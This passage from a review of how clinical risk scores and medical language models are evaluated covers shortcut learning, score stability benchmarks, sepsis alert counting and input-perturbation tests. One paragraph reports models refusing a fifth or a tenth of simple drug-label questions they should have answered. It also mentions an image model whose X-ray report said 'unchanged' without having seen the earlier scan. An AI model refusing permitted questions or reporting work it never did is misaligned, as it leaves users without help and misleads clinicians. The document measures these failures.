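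A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so the lower figure in Indiana doesn't show a failure on unfamiliar patients. The combined figure was probably high because the network could tell the two hospitals apart and pneumonia was far more common at one of them. Ranking the images purely by hospital gave an AUROC of 0.861.

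A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by drawing samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varying only each hospital's pneumonia rate, while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

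| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on images from familiar hospitals and appeared to do worse on images from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals is clear, and a deliberate change in prevalence produced it.

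DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar fault in systems that seemed accurate at detecting COVID-19 but failed in new hospitals. Researchers had recently proposed these systems, according to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington where Lee is a professor.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital doesn't always expose such shortcuts. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung. X-rays of the condition often show the chest tube that doctors use to treat it, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It would then do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need a diagnosis.

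### Clinicians' concern as a shortcut

A doctor's orders can work like the chest tube. The early Epic model described above apparently relied partly on orders that revealed what clinicians already suspected. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations, in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without any laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to the published results of models that used full records.

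How much an order reveals depends on how well doctors recognise the illness and on how closely their orders follow their suspicions. Suppose that doctors are concerned about 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it. They order lactate for 90% of the patients who concern them and 20% of the rest. Then 76% of patients with sepsis get the test, compared with 27% of the others. Yang and colleagues show that this gap is the product of two differences:

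(0.90 − 0.20) × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.49.

If the hospital started testing everyone on admission, the first difference would be zero and the order would carry no information. A model that relied on it would get worse even though neither the patients nor the disease had changed.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if the orders carry no information about the outcome beyond the doctor's concern and the rest of the record, someone who already knows both learns nothing new about the outcome from the model's score. Including the orders can still improve prediction, and the score may still be useful for passing the concern on to a colleague.

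The usual way of reporting early warnings can hide the fact that an alert came after the doctor had already acted. Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures at 10:00, the model triggers an alert at 11:00, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 17:00. Measured against the formal definition, the alert was six hours early, but it came an hour after the doctor ordered the cultures.

Deleting the orders from the inputs is not enough, because nurses who are worried about a patient also take vital signs more often. Yang and colleagues instead propose establishing when the problem first became recognisable from the record and comparing the time of the alert with it.

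1. Reviewers judge each patient's record at a series of set times, using criteria fixed in advance. At each time they see only what staff could have seen by then, without the model's scores, later care or the outcome. On the third day after pancreatic surgery, for instance, they might have the observations, the fluid from the drain and the blood results available at 06:00. They decide whether the patient has departed from the expected recovery.
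2. The last "no" and the first "yes" mark the interval in which the problem became recognisable.
3. Researchers check the model against these judgements for discrimination, calibration and false alerts, including in patients who never develop the complication.
4. They compare the time of the first alert with the interval, and with the first recorded sign that clinicians had recognised the problem, such as a note of suspicion or an order for cultures.

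Suppose the reviewers answer "no" at 06:00 and "yes" at 10:00, and the first order for cultures comes at 15:00.

| First alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 05:00 | A forecast, made before the problem was recognisable |
| 08:00 | Uncertain, because the problem became recognisable at some point between 06:00 and 10:00 |
| 12:00 | Evidence that the model recognised the problem three hours before the order |
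| 16:00 | An alert after the clinicians had acted |

An alert at 05:00 may be more valuable than one at 12:00, but there was nothing yet to recognise at 05:00, so the earlier alert supports a claim about prediction rather than recognition. Good evidence for that claim would be that the model accurately predicts later complications.

Yang and colleagues proposed the method but analysed no data with it. It would take a lot of work, because qualified reviewers have to read the same record at many points without learning the patient's outcome. Nobody can observe when a doctor first becomes worried, so the method uses an order as a stand-in. Because a routine protocol can trigger an order without any suspicion, Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with other signs. The clinicians must not see the alerts during the test, because an alert could itself prompt the order.

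### Whether prediction needs causes

Many useful predictions do not depend on causes. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unedited pneumonia model as correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic customers will die under the care they get, and the model's low estimate is right for that purpose.

Lasko and colleagues defend the use of by-products of care more generally. A radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. They see no reason why a model shouldn't use such information if it can infer it from its inputs. They add that patterns specific to one hospital are probably so common in clinical data that removing them all could ruin a model's accuracy.

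London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and that when it is, verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining how it works.

These arguments are sound for a score that describes risk under current care at the hospital that tested it, but not once the score decides who gets treatment. The pneumonia model's low score for asthmatic patients was true only as long as hospitals kept admitting them, so using it to send them home would have made it false. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because very few severely ill asthmatic patients had gone home. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to fill such gaps is usually unethical.

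Causal structure also matters when practice changes. *From Signals to Causes* (Das and Tan, 2026) sets out a simple model in which risk factors such as smoking cause disease, disease causes the outcome, and the image depends on both the disease and the scanner. Replacing the scanner therefore changes the image but not the patient's prognosis. A score based only on the parts of the image that reflect disease should remain reliable after the change, but one that uses traces of the scanner may not.

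Das and Tan present no experiments, and their model assumes that hospital practices alter the data without altering the disease or the outcome. That is reasonable for a scanner, but intensive care for asthmatic patients changed who survived. Ignoring the scanner is also not enough when pneumonia is much more common in one hospital than in another, because the correct score for the same shadow on an X-ray then differs between the hospitals, just as the correct score for sepsis differed in the outbreak example.

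Which of the four demands a hospital should insist on therefore depends on how it will use the output. A score that draws on doctors' orders may be acceptable for ranking patients they are already investigating. A hospital that wants warnings before anyone is worried needs evidence from that earlier stage, and one that wants advice on treatment needs evidence about the treatment's effect.

Someone still has to judge what counts as plausible, and that judgement may rest on less evidence than it seems to. The explanation for the asthma pattern, though convincing, began as an informed guess. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account of the pneumonia project, the researchers asked the doctors about the rule at a meeting. The doctors thought that the pattern was probably real and that most of these patients had probably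 gone straight into hospital.

Doctors' informed guesses have sometimes been badly wrong. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. A model that recommended those drugs would have satisfied most experts at the time. Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those given the placebo.

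## Scores replayed over recorded hospital stays

Researchers can study how a score changes during a hospital stay without showing it to anyone who treats the patient. They run a frozen model on the record of a finished stay as it stood at 08:00, then at 09:00, and so on until discharge. Each run may use only what staff could have known at that time. A blood result therefore enters the replay when the laboratory reported it, not when a nurse drew the sample, and a diagnosis code added after discharge never enters.

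Silent running produces the same kind of series by scoring current patients and storing the scores without displaying them. In both designs, clinicians do not see the scores during care, so their reactions cannot affect the results.

### Measuring movement

Suppose a patient has a score of 0.40 at 08:00, 0.60 at 08:05, 0.45 at 08:10 and 0.75 at 09:10.

Successive scores differ by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30, an average of 0.217, so the temporal stability, as Teinemaa and colleagues define it, is 0.78.

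CAREBench, the benchmark that Keoliya and colleagues released in October 2025, measures speed instead. It takes every pair of scores no more than ten minutes apart and averages

|f(t) − f(t′)| / |t − t′|,

where f(t) is the score at time t. Three pairs qualify here, with rates of 0.20/5 = 0.04, 0.15/5 = 0.03 and 0.05/10 = 0.005 per minute. Their average is 0.025, and a lower figure means a steadier score. The rise to 0.75 does not count because it took an hour.

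CAREBench also counts flips, the times an alert switches on or off. At its usual threshold of 0.5, this patient's alert is off, on, off and on again, so it flips three times. At 0.7 it would flip once, and at 0.3 it wouldn't flip at all. Teinemaa and colleagues rejected flips as their main measure because the count depends so much on the threshold. A hospital that has already chosen its threshold may still find flips more useful, since they are what the staff notice.

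### The CAREBench results

CAREBench draws on three public datasets, each of which supplies two prediction tasks:

- EHRShot, with the records of 6,739 Stanford patients, supplies severe high potassium and severe low blood glucose, both within an hour.
- MC-MED, which covers 118,000 emergency visits and includes heart tracings, supplies sepsis and decompensation within 90 minutes. Decompensation here means a new fast heart rate, low blood pressure or low oxygen.
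- MIMIC-IV, from a Boston hospital, supplies transfer to intensive care within six hours and death within 12 hours.

Keoliya and colleagues tested six models. XGBoost and random forest combine many decision trees. Mamba and GPT-2 are small neural networks that read the record as a sequence. An autoregressive version of GPT-2 forecasts the next entries in the record and derives a risk from them. The sixth, the language model Qwen3-32B, had no training on the tasks and wrote out its reasoning before giving a risk. The researchers froze each model and scored each patient repeatedly, adding or removing measurements at the end of the record.

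The table compares Qwen with the other five models. The paper gives no unit for the rates, so they are only useful for comparing models. Where the paper's main text and appendix give different rates for Qwen, the table lists the main text's figure first.

| Task | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, best other model | Rate, Qwen | Highest rate, other models | Flips per patient, Qwen | Flips per patient, other models |
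|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | 0.72 | 0.81 | 10.67 or 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 0.3–1.7 |
| Low glucose | 0.77 | 0.79 | 11.68 or 0.25 | 0.03 | 2.8 | 0.3–2.0 |
| Decompensation | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.8–2.2 |
| Sepsis | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Intensive care transfer | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.37 or 0.16 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.8–1.6 |
| Death in hospital | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.7–2.8 |

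Qwen had the highest rate of change on every task, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The earlier comparison, in which its potassium scores changed several hundred times as fast as XGBoost's, uses the main text's figure of 10.67. With the appendix figure of 0.28, they changed about 15 times as fast. The paper does not explain the difference. The main text's rate for intensive care transfer, 1.3675, is identical to the flip count in the appendix, so it is probably a copying error. The appendix also mistakenly repeats Qwen's accuracy on decompensation in the row for sepsis.

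In predicting death in hospital, Qwen had the highest AUROC of the six models, 0.8608, but its scores also changed the fastest. Keoliya and colleagues suggest that it did well on this task because the task draws on broad medical knowledge and the input included radiology reports.

The two measures can also rank models differently. On the same task, Qwen's scores changed about nine times as fast as GPT-2's, yet its alerts flipped less often (1.7 times per patient versus 2.8). An alert flips only when the score crosses the 0.5 threshold, so large swings on one side of it cause no flips, while small movements around it can cause many.

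The autoregressive GPT-2's scores barely moved on five of the six tasks, with rates of 0.001 or less. Among those tasks, it was the most accurate of the six models for low glucose (AUROC 0.79) and the least accurate for death in hospital (0.71). On decompensation, however, its scores moved faster than those of every other model except Qwen, and its alerts flipped 2.2 times per patient, so forecasting the record first does not guarantee a steady score.

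### Why a steady score can mislead

A constant score gets the best possible CAREBench rate, zero, just as it gets the best possible stability. Something close to this happened when Teinemaa and colleagues tested models that predicted which of 782 sepsis patients at a Dutch hospital would return to the emergency room within 28 days of discharge. XGBoost had a stability of 0.999 but an AUROC of 0.51, hardly better than chance. A random forest was slightly less stable, at 0.988, but had an AUROC of 0.61. The AUROCs are imprecise because only about 20 patients in the test set returned, but choosing by stability would have meant picking the less useful model.

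The rate of change also depends on the scale of a model's scores. Model B in the earlier table halves every score, which would halve its rate of change without changing its AUROC. Teinemaa and colleagues recalibrated each model before comparing them, because a model whose scores all lie close to 0.5 looks steady for that reason alone. Keoliya and colleagues did not report calibration, so some of the differences between their models may be due to scale.

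The tree models in CAREBench may also have been steady partly because they used only summary statistics of the 30 most common numeric measurements. One new reading therefore had little effect. This dampens noise, but a test outside those 30 cannot change the score, however alarming its result.

Both measures depend on how often data arrive. Suppose random error moves a score by 0.05 from one reading to the next. The CAREBench rate is 0.05 per minute if the readings are one minute apart and 0.005 if they are ten minutes apart, and readings 15 minutes apart don't count. Keoliya and colleagues found that rates were typically worse on the dense MC-MED data than on EHRShot. When a rise is genuine, frequent scoring gives a better result on Teinemaa and colleagues' measure. A score that climbs from 0.20 to 0.50 has a stability of 0.70 if it rises in one step and 0.97 if it rises in ten equal steps.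 Comparing two hospitals on either measure is therefore unsafe unless they score patients equally often.

Some of the movement in Qwen's figures may have occurred even if nothing in the record had changed. Keoliya and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, a setting at which a language model picks its words partly at random, and they reported no repeat runs on identical records. The experiment therefore cannot separate this randomness from an excessive response to new data. Averaging several runs would reduce the randomness but would not correct the excessive response.

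Repeat runs would make it possible to subtract the random part, because independent random error adds twice its variance to the average squared change. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also uses this rule. In the earlier example, random error added 0.005, so an average squared change of 0.012 would leave 0.007 to attribute to new data.

### Allowing for real changes in the patient

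A better measure would penalise changes in a score only when nothing in the patient's condition justified them. Teinemaa and colleagues set this as a goal for future work in 2017. Keoliya and colleagues did the same in 2025, proposing to adjust for the patient's condition and the density of the data.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) judge each revision of a model's risk estimate against the evidence. They replayed 2,000 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, half of which ended in invasive ventilation, and asked language models to estimate the risk of ventilation within 24 hours. Each model assessed the same moment twice, once from the current data alone and once with its own previous assessment added.

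The earlier assessment raised the scores of the main model, Qwen3-8B, by 9.5 percentage points on average. The new score was further from the eventual outcome in 46% of cases, closer in 30% and unchanged in the rest. The average error also rose in all eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

These models were poor predictors, so the result may not apply to better ones. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of about 0.54 either way. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.50 would have achieved.

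Zeng and Zhang then tried a filter called Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update, which keeps a revision prompted by the earlier assessment only if changes in the patient's respiratory measurements support it. If a model raises its estimate from 30% to 45% when given its previous answer, but the patient's breathing and oxygen needs haven't changed, the filter rejects the increase. The filter kept fewer revisions, and those it kept were more reliable.

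This is still not a general measure of stability, because it requires a list of the measurements that could justify a change, and the right list depends on the disease. For example, a patient may need a ventilator because of a falling level of consciousness, and a filter that uses only respiratory data could reject a correct warning.

### Counting alerts in the Epic model

Staff see alerts rather than rates of change, and the apparent number of false alerts depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues analysed scores from the second Epic Sepsis Model, which ran silently in three Boston-area hospitals. They used an alert threshold of 25, which Epic suggests for a first evaluation. Their results, given earlier, were much better when counted per patient than per prediction.

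An invented example shows how taking the maximum score hides false alerts. A patient's score passes 25 at hours 5, 20 and 40, and sepsis begins at hour 45. The per-patient analysis uses only the eight hours before onset, so it records one true alert. The hour-by-hour analysis also counts the alerts at hours 5 and 20 as false, because no sepsis followed within eight hours. Another patient has ten alerts and never develops sepsis. The per-patient analysis counts these as one false alert, and the hour-by-hour analysis counts ten. For the two patients together, the positive predictive value is 50% by the per-patient method and 1 in 13, or about 8%, by the hour-by-hour method.

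Short stays further inflate the per-patient result, because half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours and their scores had little time to reach a high maximum.

However, the hour-by-hour AUROC may understate the model's performance. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. The model gave more alerts in the first two hours than later, and 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour does not measure how well the model captured this pattern.

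Other evaluations of the second version found a smaller gap. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied were already using the model's alerts.

| Evaluation | Encounters | Local training or tuning | AUROC per stay | AUROC per prediction | Horizon per prediction |
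|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 | 8 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 | 8 hours |
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 4 hours |

Tuttle and colleagues also cite a study of 35,076 emergency department visits in which the per-patient AUROC was 0.90. Emergency patients may be easier to rank because they differ more from one another. Consistent with this, Dutta and colleagues found a per-prediction AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

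False alerts remained common despite the better AUROCs. In Wong and colleagues' study, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% per stay but only 2% to 4% per prediction at the four-hour horizon. Even with local training, the score may still have depended on clinicians' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but keeping only those made before culture or antibiotic orders caused no such drop.

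Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, almost chance. They suggest that early false alerts silence later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. The counting method may also explain part of the fall. If an alert fires six hours before onset, the mute covers all the remaining hours, and an analysis that treats those hours as having no alert counts them as misses, even though staff have already received a correct warning. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts but left the positive predictive value low.

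None of these figures measures coherence. A score that stays at 30 for two days produces a false alert every hour but never flips. A hospital therefore needs to examine both the accuracy of each prediction and how the score changes from one prediction to the next.

### Smoothing the scores or the training labels

The simplest remedy for an erratic score is to average it with its own past. In exponential smoothing, which Teinemaa and colleagues tested, the displayed score is

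s(t) = (1 − α) × f(t) + α × s(t − 1),

where f(t) is the model's new score, s(t − 1) is the previous displayed score, and α is between 0 and 1. A higher α gives more weight to the past.

Smoothing delays the response to real deterioration. Suppose a score has been steady at 0.10, then jumps to 0.60 after an alarming lactate result and stays there, and the alert threshold is 0.50. Without smoothing, the alert fires at once. With α = 0.8, the displayed score rises to 0.20, then 0.28, and does not pass 0.50 until the eighth reading. If the model runs every 15 minutes, the alert is an hour and 45 minutes late. With α = 0.5, the delay is half an hour. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the median time from alert to sepsis was only two hours, so heavy smoothing could use up most of the warning time.

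Teinemaa and colleagues found that smoothing always increased stability and usually lowered the AUROC somewhat. On their smallest datasets, including the sepsis patients, the AUROC stayed about the same or rose. Smoothing helped most with models that used a separate classifier for each length of record, because their successive scores came from different classifiers. A hospital can choose α by replaying old records and measuring how many flips smoothing removes and how many hours of warning it loses.

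In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) propose a filter that corrects the volatility of a series of forecasts and guarantees a smaller mean squared error. They tested it on simulated forecasts and on predictions of basketball game winners. A game has one fixed outcome, so the method should suit a forecast of death before discharge better than a rolling 12-hour score.

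Temporal label smoothing, the method of Yèche and colleagues, changes a model's training instead of its output. A model that predicts organ failure within 12 hours normally learns from labels that jump from 0 to 1 at 12 hours before the event. A patient may look identical at 13 hours and 11 hours before the event, yet the label is 0 at the first time and 1 at the second. Temporal label smoothing replaces the jump with a curve that rises from 0 at 24 hours before the event to 1 at the event. With one moderate setting of the curve, the label is 0.20 at 13 hours, 0.27 at 11 hours and 0.90 at one hour.

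They tested the method on two sets of intensive-care records. With thresholds set so that half of the positive predictions were correct, the model caught 92.5% of circulatory failure events, compared with 82.8% after ordinary training. It missed 152 of 2,045 events on average, while the best competing method designed for early event prediction missed 303. The gain for predicting death was smaller, from 69.7% to 71.8%. The model did slightly worse near the 12-hour boundary, where the labels differ most from the usual ones, but errors there matter less than missing an event that is about to happen.

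Yèche and colleagues measured recall and precision but not how much scores moved, so their results do not show that the method makes a score steadier. The softened labels also change what the score means. A model trained to output 0.20 at 13 hours before an event and 0.27 at 11 hours no longer estimates the chance of an event within 12 hours, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the score to read it as a probability.

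## Experiments that edit the input

Replaying a record shows how far a score moved but rarely whether it should have, because nobody knows the right score for that patient at that hour. To get around this, a researcher can change one thing in the record and run the same frozen model on both versions. The researcher still doesn't know the right score, but does know how the edit should affect it.

### A test with two halves

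A model's output should change after an edit to the decisive evidence, but not after an edit that has no bearing on the patient's health. For example, if a model has to find a patient's diastolic blood pressure when the systolic pressure was lowest, altering that diastolic reading should change the answer, but altering a temperature reading from another day should not.

| | Output changes after a decisive edit | Output stays the same after a decisive edit |
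|---|---|---|
| **Output stays the same after an irrelevant edit** | Passes both halves | A model that gives everyone the same answer |
| **Output changes after an irrelevant edit** | A model that answers at random | A model that reacts only to the wrong things |

A useless model can pass a test that uses only irrelevant edits or only decisive ones. The earlier model that gives every patient a score of 0.11 passes every test with irrelevant edits. A model that picks at random among four options changes its answer 75% of the time after any edit, so it does well on decisive edits if the test only counts changes. A stricter test requires the right answer both before and after the edit, which the random model gives on average once in 16 tries. The cough vignette described earlier provides only half of such a test, because it has no version in which the drug came first.

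Real models show the same trade-off in deciding whether to answer. *FDARxBench* (2026) tests models on questions about US drug labels, some of which they should decline to answer. GPT-5.2 declined 98.7% of those, but it also refused 20.7% of the simple factual questions it should have answered. Claude Opus refused 11.1% of the simple questions, but gave unsupported answers to 22.6% of those it should have declined. Both rates need to be reported, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the questions it should decline.

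### Tone, typing errors and gender in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a patient writes affects a language model's advice. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, and made nine edited versions of each. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more uncertain or more colourful. Simple text rules added typing errors, exclamation marks or extra spaces, or put the message in capitals or lower case.

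Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. Llama-3-8B then labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other medical resource.

The models sampled their words partly at random, so their advice could change even when the message didn't. To correct for this, the researchers reran the original messages and subtracted how often the advice changed anyway. After this correction, edits increased how often advice about managing at home changed by 12.9 percentage points for colourful language, 9.8 for uncertain language, 7.8 for a swapped gender, 7.0 for typing errors and 5.4 for capitals. The increases were smaller for advice about seeing a clinician, at 5.4 points for colourful language and 3.1 for typing errors.

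Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so comparing it before and after the edits would have missed the problem. The models gave some patients worse advice and others better advice. Colourful language, for example, added 5.9 points to the rate at which models wrongly switched to telling patients to manage at home.

In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose exam-style cases, in some versions after a simulated conversation. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points for all seven edits. It fell about as much with capital letters as with a swapped gender. Because the losses were so similar across such different edits, something common to all the edited runs may have contributed.

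A follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared the models with physicians. Ten physicians made the same three decisions about original and edited cases. Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority view on the original case served as the correct answer. GPT-4o agreed with it 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). But its accuracy fell by 10.1 points on the versions in colourful language.

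Because a rewrite might have changed the medical facts by accident, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same for both versions. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over two gender edits and two tone edits.

| | Overall | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
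| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

In every other row, the overall figure is the average of the figures for the three decisions, but DeepSeek's three figures average −10.9. If its figure for managing at home were −10.7 instead of −0.7, the average would be −14.2, so the paper may be missing a digit.

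The comparison with physicians is less impressive than it looks because it includes only cases where at least two of three physicians gave the same answer both times, which helps keep the physicians' figure near zero. The models' losses are more informative because the researchers did not choose the cases by how the models behaved. MedGemma was the most stable model but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, so stability is again weak evidence that a model is good.

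The two studies differ on the direction of the harm. The first emphasises patients who lose care after an edit, while the second found that edits often made the models recommend even more unnecessary care. They used different models and different software to write the edits. The first study's measure of reduced care also counts changes in only one direction, so it cannot show whether opposite changes were as common. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues say they set out to show that advice changes, and do not claim that any particular change will recur.

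### Drug names and altered exam answers

Patients often say "Tylenol" instead of "acetaminophen", the name used in textbooks. Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in two sets of medical exam questions, using pairs of names that physicians had annotated. The models' accuracy fell by 1% to 10%.

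The researchers suspect that part of the fall came from test questions that had leaked into the models' training data. A model that has memorised a question may no longer recognise it under another drug name. In that case, memorisation had inflated the original accuracy, and the fall does not measure how well the model knows that the two names mean the same drug.

Changing a name can also determine a model's answer. *What's in a Name?* (2026) gave models invented drugs whose names had real endings, such as "tablecillin". The models often treated these drugs as real members of the class suggested by the ending. Larger models did this more than smaller ones in the multiple-choice task. Guessing that "tablecillin" is a penicillin is understandable, because such endings indicate a drug's class, but treating it as a real drug is a mistake.

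In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) edited the answer options instead of the question. In 68 multiple-choice exam questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which became the correct answer. The patient and the medical reasoning stayed the same.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall, in points |
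|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar answer patterns. Scores fell least for the two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. But the altered questions are also harder, because a candidate has to reject every other option and can no longer just recognise the right one. No group of doctors took both versions, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to this added difficulty. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's fall runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

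### Who decides that an edit is irrelevant

All of these results depend on a judgement that the edit did not matter, and researchers often make that judgement themselves. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) made its colourful edits by instructing a language model to add colourful language so that the patient sounds "more expressive". The model might turn "my chest hurts" into "my chest is killing me", and a nurse could reasonably treat the second patient as more urgent. In the first patient-message study, the colourful versions of the cancer cases were about 15% longer than the originals, so the edits may have added new content.

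Gender can also be relevant. *The Medium is the Message* excludes cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, but sex affects the risk of many conditions that both men and women get. One of its example messages comes from a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters who asks when she would need a drug to prevent strokes. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score doctors have long used for this decision, gives women an extra point, so changing her to a man would remove a fact that some doctors would use.

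It is even harder to judge whether social facts are relevant. The workshop paper *Robust or Suggestible?* calls attributes such as education and marital status clinically irrelevant to predicting drug side effects. They don't directly affect how a drug works in the body, but a patient who lives alone may have nobody to notice early confusion or check the dose, so a doctor might want to know whether the patient lives alone.

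Even a mechanical edit needs checking. Bedi and colleagues began with 100 exam questions, and only 68 remained in the test after a clinician checked each altered version. Without this check, up to a third of the answers marked correct could have been wrong.

The best safeguard in these studies is to have independent physicians judge both versions without seeing the model's output. But Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the same yes-or-no decision on two versions does not prove them equivalent. A physician might send both patients to a clinic but want one of them seen the same day.

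### Noise and missing values

For a risk score with numeric inputs, a natural irrelevant edit is to change an input by no more than ordinary measurement error. How often such an edit flips an alert depends on both the model and how close patients' scores are to the alert threshold. Suppose each extra breath per minute adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a patient's risk, and nurses' counts have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 breaths per minute. The counting error then makes the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 0.2.

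With an alert threshold of 0.30, a patient at 0.29 is only 0.05 below the threshold in log-odds, so about 40% of the noisy copies of that record will trigger an alert. A patient at 0.10 is 1.35 below it, and almost none of that patient's copies will. The same model can therefore look fragile on one ward and stable on another. Reporting how much the score changes, as well as the number of flips, avoids this problem. Some of the patients whose advice changed in the patient-message studies may also have been borderline cases.

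Adding noise is a fair test if the noise is smaller than the difference between two scans of an unchanged patient, but larger noise may hide a real finding.

Deleting a value, by contrast, tests how a model handles missing information. The output should stay the same if the value was irrelevant, and become less certain or be withheld if the value was decisive. Many models instead fill the gap with an average. If someone deletes an alarming lactate of 6 and the software fills in 1.5, the score falls as if the test had come back normal.

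Image models can make a similar mistake. *TiBiX* (2024) gives an example in which a model wrote a chest X-ray report without access to the patient's earlier scan, yet still used the word "unchanged". This is only one example, but it shows how withholding an input can reveal that a model reported a comparison it never made.

Covering part of an image is a common way to look for shortcuts, but a negative result can be misleading. In the pneumonia study described earlier, covering the metal marker in the corner would have removed one clue to the hospital and left many others.

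### CLIR-Bench

*CLIR-Bench*, the question-answering benchmark mentioned earlier, appeared in July 2026 and applies both halves of the test to hospital measurements. It has 6,600 multiple-choice questions about 500 intensive care stays, divided equally among 11 tasks. Some tasks cover the past, such as how creatinine changed over time, and others require a forecast or a decision. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

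GPT-5.4 mini had the best overall score, 50.15%, followed by Kimi 2.6 with 49.09%. GPT-5.4 mini correctly answered 93% of the questions that asked for a summary, but only 7% of those that asked for the range of the next measurement. Both models' scores on each task are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that the researchers gave them only 60 of the 600 questions per task. If so, the overall scores are uncertain by about three points either way, and the difference between the two models is too small to show which is better.

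The benchmark records which measurements determine each answer, so the researchers could run a model under four conditions:

- *Full series*: the model sees the question and the whole record.
- *Question only*: it sees the question and the options but no measurements.
- *Evidence only*: it sees the question and just the decisive measurements.
- *Evidence removed*: it sees everything except the decisive measurements.

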